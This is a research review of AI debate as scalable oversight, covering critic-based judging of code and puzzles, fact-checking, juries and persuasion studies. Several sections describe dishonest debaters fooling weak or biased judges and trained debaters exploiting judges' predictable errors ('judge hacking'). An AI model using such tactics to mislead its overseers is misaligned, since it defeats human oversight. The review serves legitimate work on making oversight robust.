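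On these questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with debate or a consultant, while the weaker judges were more accurate with a consultant. In debate, the opponent had to attack the model's answer every time, even though the answer was usually right. A critic that could agree with the answer might keep the benefit of debate and avoid some of the harm.

### A critic that can agree

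Elasky and colleagues tested such a critic in May 2026. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of the same model read the solution and said whether it agreed. Both then wrote two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the problem and the full solution throughout.

The researchers used 976 programming-competition problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They used hidden tests to check whether a program was correct, and a puzzle solution had to match the answer exactly.

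A critic could help even a judge who can see an entire program. Suppose the program should return the largest number in a list, but it starts by setting the largest number so far to zero. A judge might read the code and miss the mistake. If the critic proposes the list −3, −7, the judge can trace the program, see that it returns zero instead of −3, and reject the program. The judge can check this example in a few steps, even though finding it takes some insight.

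Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge who accepts everything can look accurate when most solutions are correct. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, *b* is the number of times it gave the verdict wrongly, and *c* is the number of times it should have given the verdict but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge who accepts 63 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 18 of the 30 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 81% and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

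The table gives macro-F1 for four procedures, ranging from one where the judge sees only the solution to one where the judge reads a full debate. In the third, the judge sees the critic's opening assessment but no speeches. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the consultant defends its own answer.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
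| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings. It made no significant difference in the last two, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points there. In the first three pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions with debate than with a consultant, and rejected correct ones at about the same rate.

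Debate's gain over consultancy on code depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example itself. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 with a consultant, but only from 0.833 to 0.847 with debate. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy score more than the debate score, and Elasky and colleagues treat the remaining 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate.

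Adding a second consultant that separately solved the problem and defended its solution did not help the judge as much as adding a critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the second consultant made no significant difference, and for the smaller pair it lowered the judge's score by 5.6 points. Extra computation alone therefore probably does not explain the gain on code. The researchers did not run this control on the puzzles.

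### One critique does most of the work

Removing the speeches barely changed the results. In 94 to 99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening assessment gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate. Kenton and colleagues had also found that extra rounds did not help.

Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend a shorter procedure for developers who need a single verdict on each solution. A model answers, a critic checks the answer once, and the judge reads both. In the 2018 argument for debate, a reply matters because it lets an honest debater expose an opponent's false objection, but the critic in these tests had no reason to lie. The results show that rebuttals add little when the critic is trying to be accurate, but not whether a judge could do without them if the critic were trying to win.

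### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks its claims instead of just repeating them.

To test whether the critic assessed solutions better than the judge, they compared the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with a solution against the verdicts of a judge who saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three successful pairings. It was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing. A more obvious test is whether a model checks solutions better than it produces them, but this did not predict which pairings succeeded. All the debaters passed it, solving 60 to 74% of the problems but scoring 76 to 91% when checking solutions.

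A further trial supports this part of the explanation. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that also served as critic, the gain from debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate did not get worse, but it helped less because the stronger judge already judged better from the solution alone, scoring 0.801 compared with 0.661 for the smaller judge.

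The researchers reviewed correct verdicts to see whether judges had checked the criticism, and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the successful pairings did so at least 78% of the time under every procedure. For the gpt-oss judge, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

The evidence that checking matters is weaker, because both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings. In no pairing did a judge repeat the claims of a critic that was better than the judge. Such a judge would presumably still improve by copying a better source. In every successful pairing, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own, which is also consistent with copying.

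*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, updated online in June 2026) reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurred because critics tend to fail on harder problems. Even so, the researchers concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, although the prompts told them to check for themselves.

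A judge who mostly follows the critic can still give more accurate verdicts, but only while the critic is honest. One reader with experience of earlier debate experiments objected that the procedure was a grader with extra steps, and that oversight research needs to test models that try to deceive the judge. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate was not adversarial and said they wanted to train models in both cooperative and competitive versions.

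They also caution against treating their condition as a law, since it comes from only five pairings. In each, the debater and judge belonged to the same family of models, so they may share blind spots. The puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, so it is hard to separate the critic's advantage from general differences in ability.

### Mathematics

The May preprint left mathematics out because a solution's final number can be right when its reasoning is wrong. In a pilot debate, a proposer gave a correct value but assumed without proof that one kind of sequence was the best possible, and the critic accepted the assumption. A strict judge who rejected that solution would have been marked wrong. In another pilot debate, the proposer misread a problem about sharing sweets among 25 students and answered 300. The critic checked the arithmetic and agreed, but the official answer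 was different.

The June update nevertheless added three pairings on competition mathematics, each with more than 700 problems. The researchers had first corrected many of the answers in one of the three datasets. The scores are again macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
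| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairings as successes because debate significantly beat consultancy. Together with the earlier results, that makes five successes in eight. But consultancy was a poor baseline here because, in all three pairings, hearing the proposer defend its solution made the judge less accurate than seeing the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, full debate helped only the larger Qwen pair. It lowered the smaller Qwen pair's score by five points and made almost no difference to gpt-oss, where it did little more than undo the harm caused by the proposer's speeches.

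The gains also look larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy. For the larger Qwen pair, debate's lead over consultancy was 15.5 points in macro-F1 but 2.5 in accuracy, probably because the judge rejected very few incorrect solutions after hearing a consultant, so a few more rejections greatly improved its F1 for that verdict. The difference between the two measures was smaller elsewhere. On the puzzles, accuracy rose by about 11 points with both pairs of models, and on code it rose by 7.6 with the larger Qwen pair.

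The reader who objected to the cooperative format also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because debate led judges to accept and reject solutions in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues replied with the accuracy figures and Youden's J, which is zero for any judge who guesses, however often it says "correct". Debate also significantly beat consultancy on Youden's J in all five successful pairings.

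### When the answer key is wrong

Elasky and Nakasako had reported four months before the update that debate did not meaningfully improve on consultancy in Python programming or on an earlier set of ARC puzzles. This was true both when GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge and when Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as the judge. Qwen3-8B produced correct solutions in only 6% of the puzzle debates, so it may have been of little use as a critic.

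An inaccurate answer key can also hide or distort the effect of debate. In experiments with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked incorrect when they saw a debate, but only 30% when they saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues attributed this to faulty tasks rather than debate, and their automated audit later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters correctly produced ten dates and the judge accepted them, but the test required nine.

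Faulty tests can affect debate more than other methods. A critic can truthfully predict that a sound program will fail one, and a proposer can truthfully defend a program that has failed one. The benchmark then counts a judge's good decision as a mistake.

### How a few fact-checks can mislead a judge

A small experiment published online in April 2026 found that giving a judge a way to check the critic's claims can hurt, although it should help if checking those claims is what makes debate work. Unlike the programming and puzzle tests, the experiment used a hidden source, and the judge could ask another model whether particular statements agreed with it.

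Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions three times. The questions were about three invented continents, each described in a page-long source. One copy, the dishonest debater, was assigned the wrong answer. The judge was either the same model or a smaller one with 8 billion parameters. Each entry in the table is the share of 318 debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Judge | No checks | Up to one | Up to two | Up to five |
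|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With one check, the number of debates the larger judge got wrong rose from 6 to 28, too large an increase to put down to chance. The smaller judge's change with one check could easily be due to chance. The larger judge made no errors in 39 debates with up to 20 checks, but at the five-check error rate, a run of 39 debates without errors would still happen about one time in eight.

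The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from badly worded questions. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government had paid a fine of iron "without dispute". The description said the government paid but did not mention a dispute. The checking model replied "no" instead of saying that the text did not address the point, which made the honest debater look unreliable. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater's whole case.

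Better checking software could prevent the first kind of mistake. The second is a problem for any judge who can check only a few claims, because the judge must already partly understand the argument to choose the claim that decides the question. A critic that supplies a decisive test, like the list of negative numbers, makes that choice easier.

### Resolving the disagreement first

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that the models try to settle their disagreement before the judge decides. Their procedure adapts techniques from human mediation. In each turn, both models look for the crux, meaning the premise or step on which their answers depend, and then either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its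 answer.

The researchers chose 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across three datasets and both judges.

| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
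| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate advice from both models | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Cooperation | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| More accurate of the two models, alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The judge alone did badly partly because it had to choose among all the options. Once it knew the two models' answers, it could have picked one at random and been right half the time, and debate did no better than that. Cooperation beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but separate advice from the two models beat cooperation for GPT-4o and Claude. On average, cooperation was also slightly less accurate than always trusting the better model, although a real supervisor might not know which model was better.

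Jiang and colleagues give an approximate formula that explains why the judge's ability matters so little under cooperation. Ignoring rare cases in which the judge rejects both models' answers,

accuracy ≈ *P*(both models end up right) + *q* × *P*(they still disagree),

where *q* is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two conflicting answers. In debate the models always disagree, so accuracy is simply *q*. With cooperation, they reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge was therefore checking almost nothing, and the procedure worked much like multi-agent debate with a judge added at the end.

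This makes cooperation a doubtful replacement for judged debate as a form of oversight. If the models agree on a wrong answer, neither will argue against it. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and say that a dishonest model would threaten debate and cooperation about equally, but they did not test that claim. In their procedure, a dishonest model needs only to persuade its partner, because the judge will then almost certainly approve. Their results also depend on the judge's ability. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude, cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by about three points with stronger ones.

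### Whether one explanation fits

Most of these results fit a broad version of Elasky and colleagues' condition, in which debate helps when the debaters have or find information that the judge lacks but can use. Debaters have an obvious advantage when they can read a source that is hidden from the judge. When there was no hidden source, Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain from debates between copies of itself, and Gemma 7B may have been unable to use the debaters' arguments. A stronger judge gained less from the Qwen critic because the judge could already find many of the mistakes. Jiang and colleagues' judges knew much less than the debaters but could not tell which of two sophisticated arguments was right.

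In this broad form, however, the explanation can account for almost any failure after the fact by saying that the judge could not use the argument. Elasky and colleagues made it more precise by comparing the critic with the judge, but Kenton and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues did not measure their models this way. Elasky and colleagues also say their test does not apply neatly to debates with two assigned sides, where one model may have to argue for something it would reject.

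The role of judges' own checking is the least settled question. Kenton and colleagues' judges did no better, and sometimes worse, when they reasoned for themselves, while the judges who gained from Elasky and colleagues' critics usually worked through the problem. These newer judges may be better at checking. Fact-checking made the Llama judges worse because they checked the wrong claims or misunderstood the replies, so the amount of checking cannot be all that matters.

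The debate format could also limit the benefit. In all of these experiments, models argued in ordinary prose, but the theoretical guarantees for debate apply to structured protocols that force a debater to commit to precise claims. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the prose format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. None of the experiments described here with a fully informed judge compared prose with a structured protocol on the same questions.

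Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test whether a critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate. This check is practical for programming, where running tests can show who was right. For a research plan or a long-term forecast, a developer would have to measure the critic's advantage on easier questions with known answers and assume it carried over to harder ones.

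## Human judges, their prior beliefs and their errors

Unlike a judge who has never read the story under debate, supervisors often have an opinion before they hear any arguments, and sometimes it is wrong. Debate helps them only if it corrects wrong opinions more often than it overturns right ones. Two experiments measured this by asking people for an answer before and after a debate.

### Starting from a false belief

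Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror molecules. Each pair has a true claim and a false one, and each claim fits a broader belief about the subject. For example, one pair has the true claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and the false claim that it only funded research into them in the 1970s. Someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft may accept the false claim.

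Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The debater with the false claim also had to defend the false belief behind it. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. The judges had no verified quotations, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. Each person judged one debate or consultancy.

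| Condition | Judges | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

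The last two sample sizes were calculated from the reported percentages. The five sample sizes add up to 493, 14 fewer than the 507 judgments that Carro and colleagues say they analysed. Only the gain in the second row was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028).

In the debate condition, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. After consultancy, 16 of 39 people corrected a wrong answer and 18 of 41 abandoned a right one. People who started with the right answer were therefore far more likely to keep it after debate than after consultancy, but debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers.

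This is good evidence that debate moved people toward the correct answers, but not that it made them reliable. After debate, they gave 53 correct answers out of 92 (57.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The difference from the 48.8% accuracy after consultancy could also be due to chance. Among the 45 people who began with a false belief about the subject as a whole, accuracy on the specific claim rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so more than half were still wrong.

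The evidence that corrections carry over to related claims is weaker. In the third condition, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4% (95% interval 49% to 67%), which is not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit did carry over, because accuracy was almost the same as when people answered about the debated claim. But the interval for that difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show that accuracy was similar in the two cases.

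The judges also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After a debate, those who gave at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same pool. Average confidence rose most after consultancy, from 57 to 73, but accuracy did not rise. A judge's confidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the judge heard one side or two.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

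Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already held strong views. From 650 candidates they recruited 34 judges who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued with access to reference sources, and judges could question it between rounds. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

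The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them 7.5 points less accurate but made sceptics 5 points more accurate. The 4.7-point gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2).

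Before the debates, sceptics judged 62% of the claims correctly and mainstream judges 64%, so a person's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether a particular answer was wrong. The judges' first answers are a better guide to what happens when someone starts out mistaken. The table covers mainstream judges, and its debate row is calculated from the reported changes of answer.

| What the judge heard | Started right and stayed right | Started wrong and became right |
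|---|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for the correct answer | 91% | 78% |
| A consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 39% | 9% |
| A debate | 87% | 43% |

Debate was almost as good as honest advice for judges who started with the right answer, but much worse for those who started with the wrong one, because the opponent gave them reasons to keep their mistake. Mainstream judges corrected 42% of their wrong answers across honest and dishonest consultancies combined, almost the same share as after debate. So in this group, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of debate was that judges more often kept their right answers.

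In Rahman and colleagues' study, half of the judges in both groups who were right gave up their answer when a consultant contradicted them, and three-quarters of those who were wrong accepted a correction. These results are evidence against the paper's claim that a consultant who disagrees with the judge often triggers resistance. The judges who did resist were confident ones in debates. Debate corrected 62% of wrong answers held with a confidence of 40 or less, but only 33% of those held with a confidence above 70.

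### Models in place of people

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers would like to use models as judges. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates about technology to eight models. The table gives the results for the five commercial models and for Gemma-3-4B, the one small open model whose accuracy changed significantly.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | *p* |
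|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Carro and colleagues conclude that weaker models do not correct their judgments through debate. The commercial models may have failed to do so mainly because they had few mistakes to correct, since they probably learned most of the facts in training. Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the human judges, even after its accuracy appeared to fall. Debate more clearly harmed Gemma, which did no better than chance afterward.

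Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false belief about the subject so that the judges would start out wrong. Among these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. Unlike people who hold a false belief, the models were told to answer from the assigned point of view and also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the results may therefore reflect how a model balances conflicting instructions.

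Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their human judges. With these personas, GPT-4o judged 78.5% of debates correctly when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But it imitated the people poorly. After debates, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the people 66% of the time with their personas and 68% of the time without. Two judges deciding independently, one as accurate as the people and the other as accurate as GPT-4o with personas, would agree about 61% of the time by chance.

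Models can therefore be more accurate than people on some subjects, yet their answers may not show how people would respond. An earlier paper by Carro, Mester and colleagues, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), contains a similar warning about subjective questions, where a judge's prior beliefs matter most. Khan and colleagues used questions about stories that the judges could not see, and human judges did better than model judges under every procedure tested.

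### Deferring to the system under review

A supervisor may also have a prior belief about the AI system itself. If the system is usually right, the supervisor has good reason to trust it, but that trust can make its mistakes harder to notice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Confirmation Bias*, in work led by Modulo Research.

Recchia and colleagues began with an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. In the original transcripts for MMLU exam questions, conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when the final answer was correct and 5.6 when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

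An invented example shows why this strategy can look like oversight. A person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70. The model scores 75 and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, the pair scores 40 + 45 = 85. This is higher than either scores alone, but the person has caught none of the model's 15 mistakes on the 60 questions that needed checking. On harder questions, where the person knows none of the answers, the pair scores 75, the same as the model alone.

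In a pilot with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. Others also read a one-turn debate in which the model argued for each answer, and they scored 73%, not significantly different from the model. The short debate may have improved people's accuracy, but not beyond that of the model they were checking.

The main experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its argument. This guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

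The main experiment did not include debate, and Recchia and colleagues say their null results mean little for more elaborate procedures. The bias they describe is probably a smaller problem when two copies of a model argue for assigned sides, because the judge cannot tell which answer the model would have given. Elasky and colleagues recommend a short procedure in which the judge reads a model's solution and then a critique. The bias matters more there, because a judge who trusts the model that wrote the solution may dismiss a sound objection.

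### When the judge's errors are predictable

The UK's AI Security Institute lists systematic human error as a research problem. In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, it attributes such error to people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the cognitive and social sciences should therefore play a major part in making AI systems behave as people want.

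Random mistakes do relatively little damage to debate. If a judge misjudges any claim one time in ten, purely by chance, a dishonest debater gains nothing by choosing one claim over another, and taking the majority of several judgments removes most of the errors. Predictable mistakes are worse because a debater can aim for them. Suppose a judge is always wrong about the same 10% of claims, and a dishonest debater who knows which they are can steer the debate to any of 20 unrelated claims. The chance that at least one of the 20 is a claim the judge gets wrong is

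1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

A judge who is right about 90% of claims can still decide most debates wrongly if a debater seeks out the claims the judge gets wrong. If the verdicts serve as rewards, training will favour this kind of exploitation, known as judge hacking.

One proposed remedy is a jury of several judges. Carro and colleagues credit the idea to AISI's agenda and to a 2025 post by Geoffrey Irving for The Alignment Project, a research fund. They also cite Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that diverse juries could reduce the risk from systematic errors. If the example above had seven judges with independent blind spots, each covering 10% of claims, the majority would be wrong on about 0.3% of claims. The dishonest debater's chance of finding such a claim among 20 would fall from 88% to about 5%. If all seven judges had the same blind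 spots, the chance would remain at 88%.

Carro and colleagues formed 72 juries, each combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate. In a plain majority vote, the juries were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. With this weighting, one judge with a confidence of 90 can outvote two with a confidence of 40 each.

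Weighted voting had the highest accuracy of any procedure in the human experiments, and its gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). But most of that gain came from the debates. Individual judges in a largely overlapping pool were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so combining their votes added only one to four points. Weighted voting was right in two more groups than plain voting, out of 72.

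Discussion helped people even less. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a coordinator. Their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In mixed groups, where each person discussed the debate with two models assigned to opposite claims, accuracy rose by about three points, which was not statistically significant.

Results from panels of model judges partly supported the argument for diversity. The researchers told some members of each panel to hold a true belief about the subject and others to hold a false one. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. When the seven judges were a mixture of models with different personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006). With three copies of Claude, an instruction to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.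 The drop was largest in panels where most members had been right.

The copies tended to follow the majority rather than the truth. In panels of seven, outvoted judges who were right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, outvoted judges gave up the correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so these results cannot show which made the difference. They also did not test mixed panels that voted without discussion, which would be closer to the calculation above.

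None of these experiments let debaters search for claims that most jurors would get wrong, which is the threat that motivates using a jury. The researchers assigned the claims instead. Carro and colleagues accept that their results concern average performance, whereas a jury judging an untrustworthy system has to work even in the worst case.

### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Human judges may also have to resist advocates more persuasive than any person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared in advance. They moved people's agreement with a policy 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat on an unrelated subject. The AI systems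 moved it 4.6 points more.

The AI system's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

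Among people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would not protect a training process, because there a judge's verdict becomes a reward straight away.

Each conversation had only one persuader, so these experiments cannot show whether an equally persuasive opponent would cancel the effect. Debate rules can remove the advantage of saying more by giving both sides the same word limit, as Carro and colleagues did. The honest debater still has to expose false claims within that limit, because the rules cannot make the judge better at recognising them.

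The closest evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues' comparison, which used GPT-4o as the persuader. Among mainstream judges, adding an opponent removed most of the harm that a dishonest consultant did when arguing alone, but also much of the benefit of an honest one.

More persuasive debaters might help judges reach the right answer. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, but those debates were about stories on which the judges had no prior opinion. None of these experiments tested whether the same holds for people who already believe the wrong answer.

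## Training debaters to win

A debater trained on a judge's verdicts learns to argue in whatever way wins. This should make the model more accurate if the truth is easier to defend than a lie, but better at deception if the judge's weaknesses are easier to exploit than the problem is to solve. Khan and colleagues selected the best of 16 arguments, which limited them to what the model already tended to write. Training, by contrast, can produce tactics that the original model would almost never have tried.

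### Early training on hidden stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained debaters based on Claude 2 to argue over two-choice QuALITY questions about passages the judge could not see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and reinforcement learning rewarded the argument the judge favoured. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers. Over 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Each figure is an average across all the debaters, so the gain came from training the judge. The debaters got better at winning, but the judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters.

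In 2024 Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed and did find a gain from training the debaters. Their paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, again used QuALITY questions about stories hidden from the judge. The debaters were copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had first trained on earlier human verdicts. At each of its two turns, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each, giving four possible endings. The value of a speech was the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's side across the endings that followed it.

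Suppose one opening speech leads to endings with confidences of 80% and 60%, and the other to endings with 50% and 30%. The speeches are worth 0.7 and 0.4. The researchers used a version of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Their version sets a target for how strongly the model should prefer the better speech:

1 / (1 + *e*^(−7 × (0.7 − 0.4))) ≈ 0.89.

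Two speeches of equal value would give a target of 0.5, which means no preference.

This stage of training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points without using the correct answers. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no similar gain. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had at first. Its skill also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge that it had not faced in training. Across versions of the debater, success with this judge and success with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the training judge.

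Rebuttal contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy, in which neither side answers the other. One-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. Through competition, the model had learned to give the judge more evidence from a source the judge could not see, a different skill from solving a problem correctly.

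### Alice, Bob and a weaker judge

In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate could teach that second skill. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution, so training in either role changed both. The judge, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained. Alice's reward was her share of the judge's eight votes, *r*, and Bob's was 1 − *r*.

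The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge voted on Alice's solution without input from Bob, and with training on the true answers, which served as an approximate upper limit. In the debate and RLAIF runs, they used the true answers only to measure progress.

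To detect hacking, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge accepts *a* right solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right solutions and *d* wrong ones, then

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

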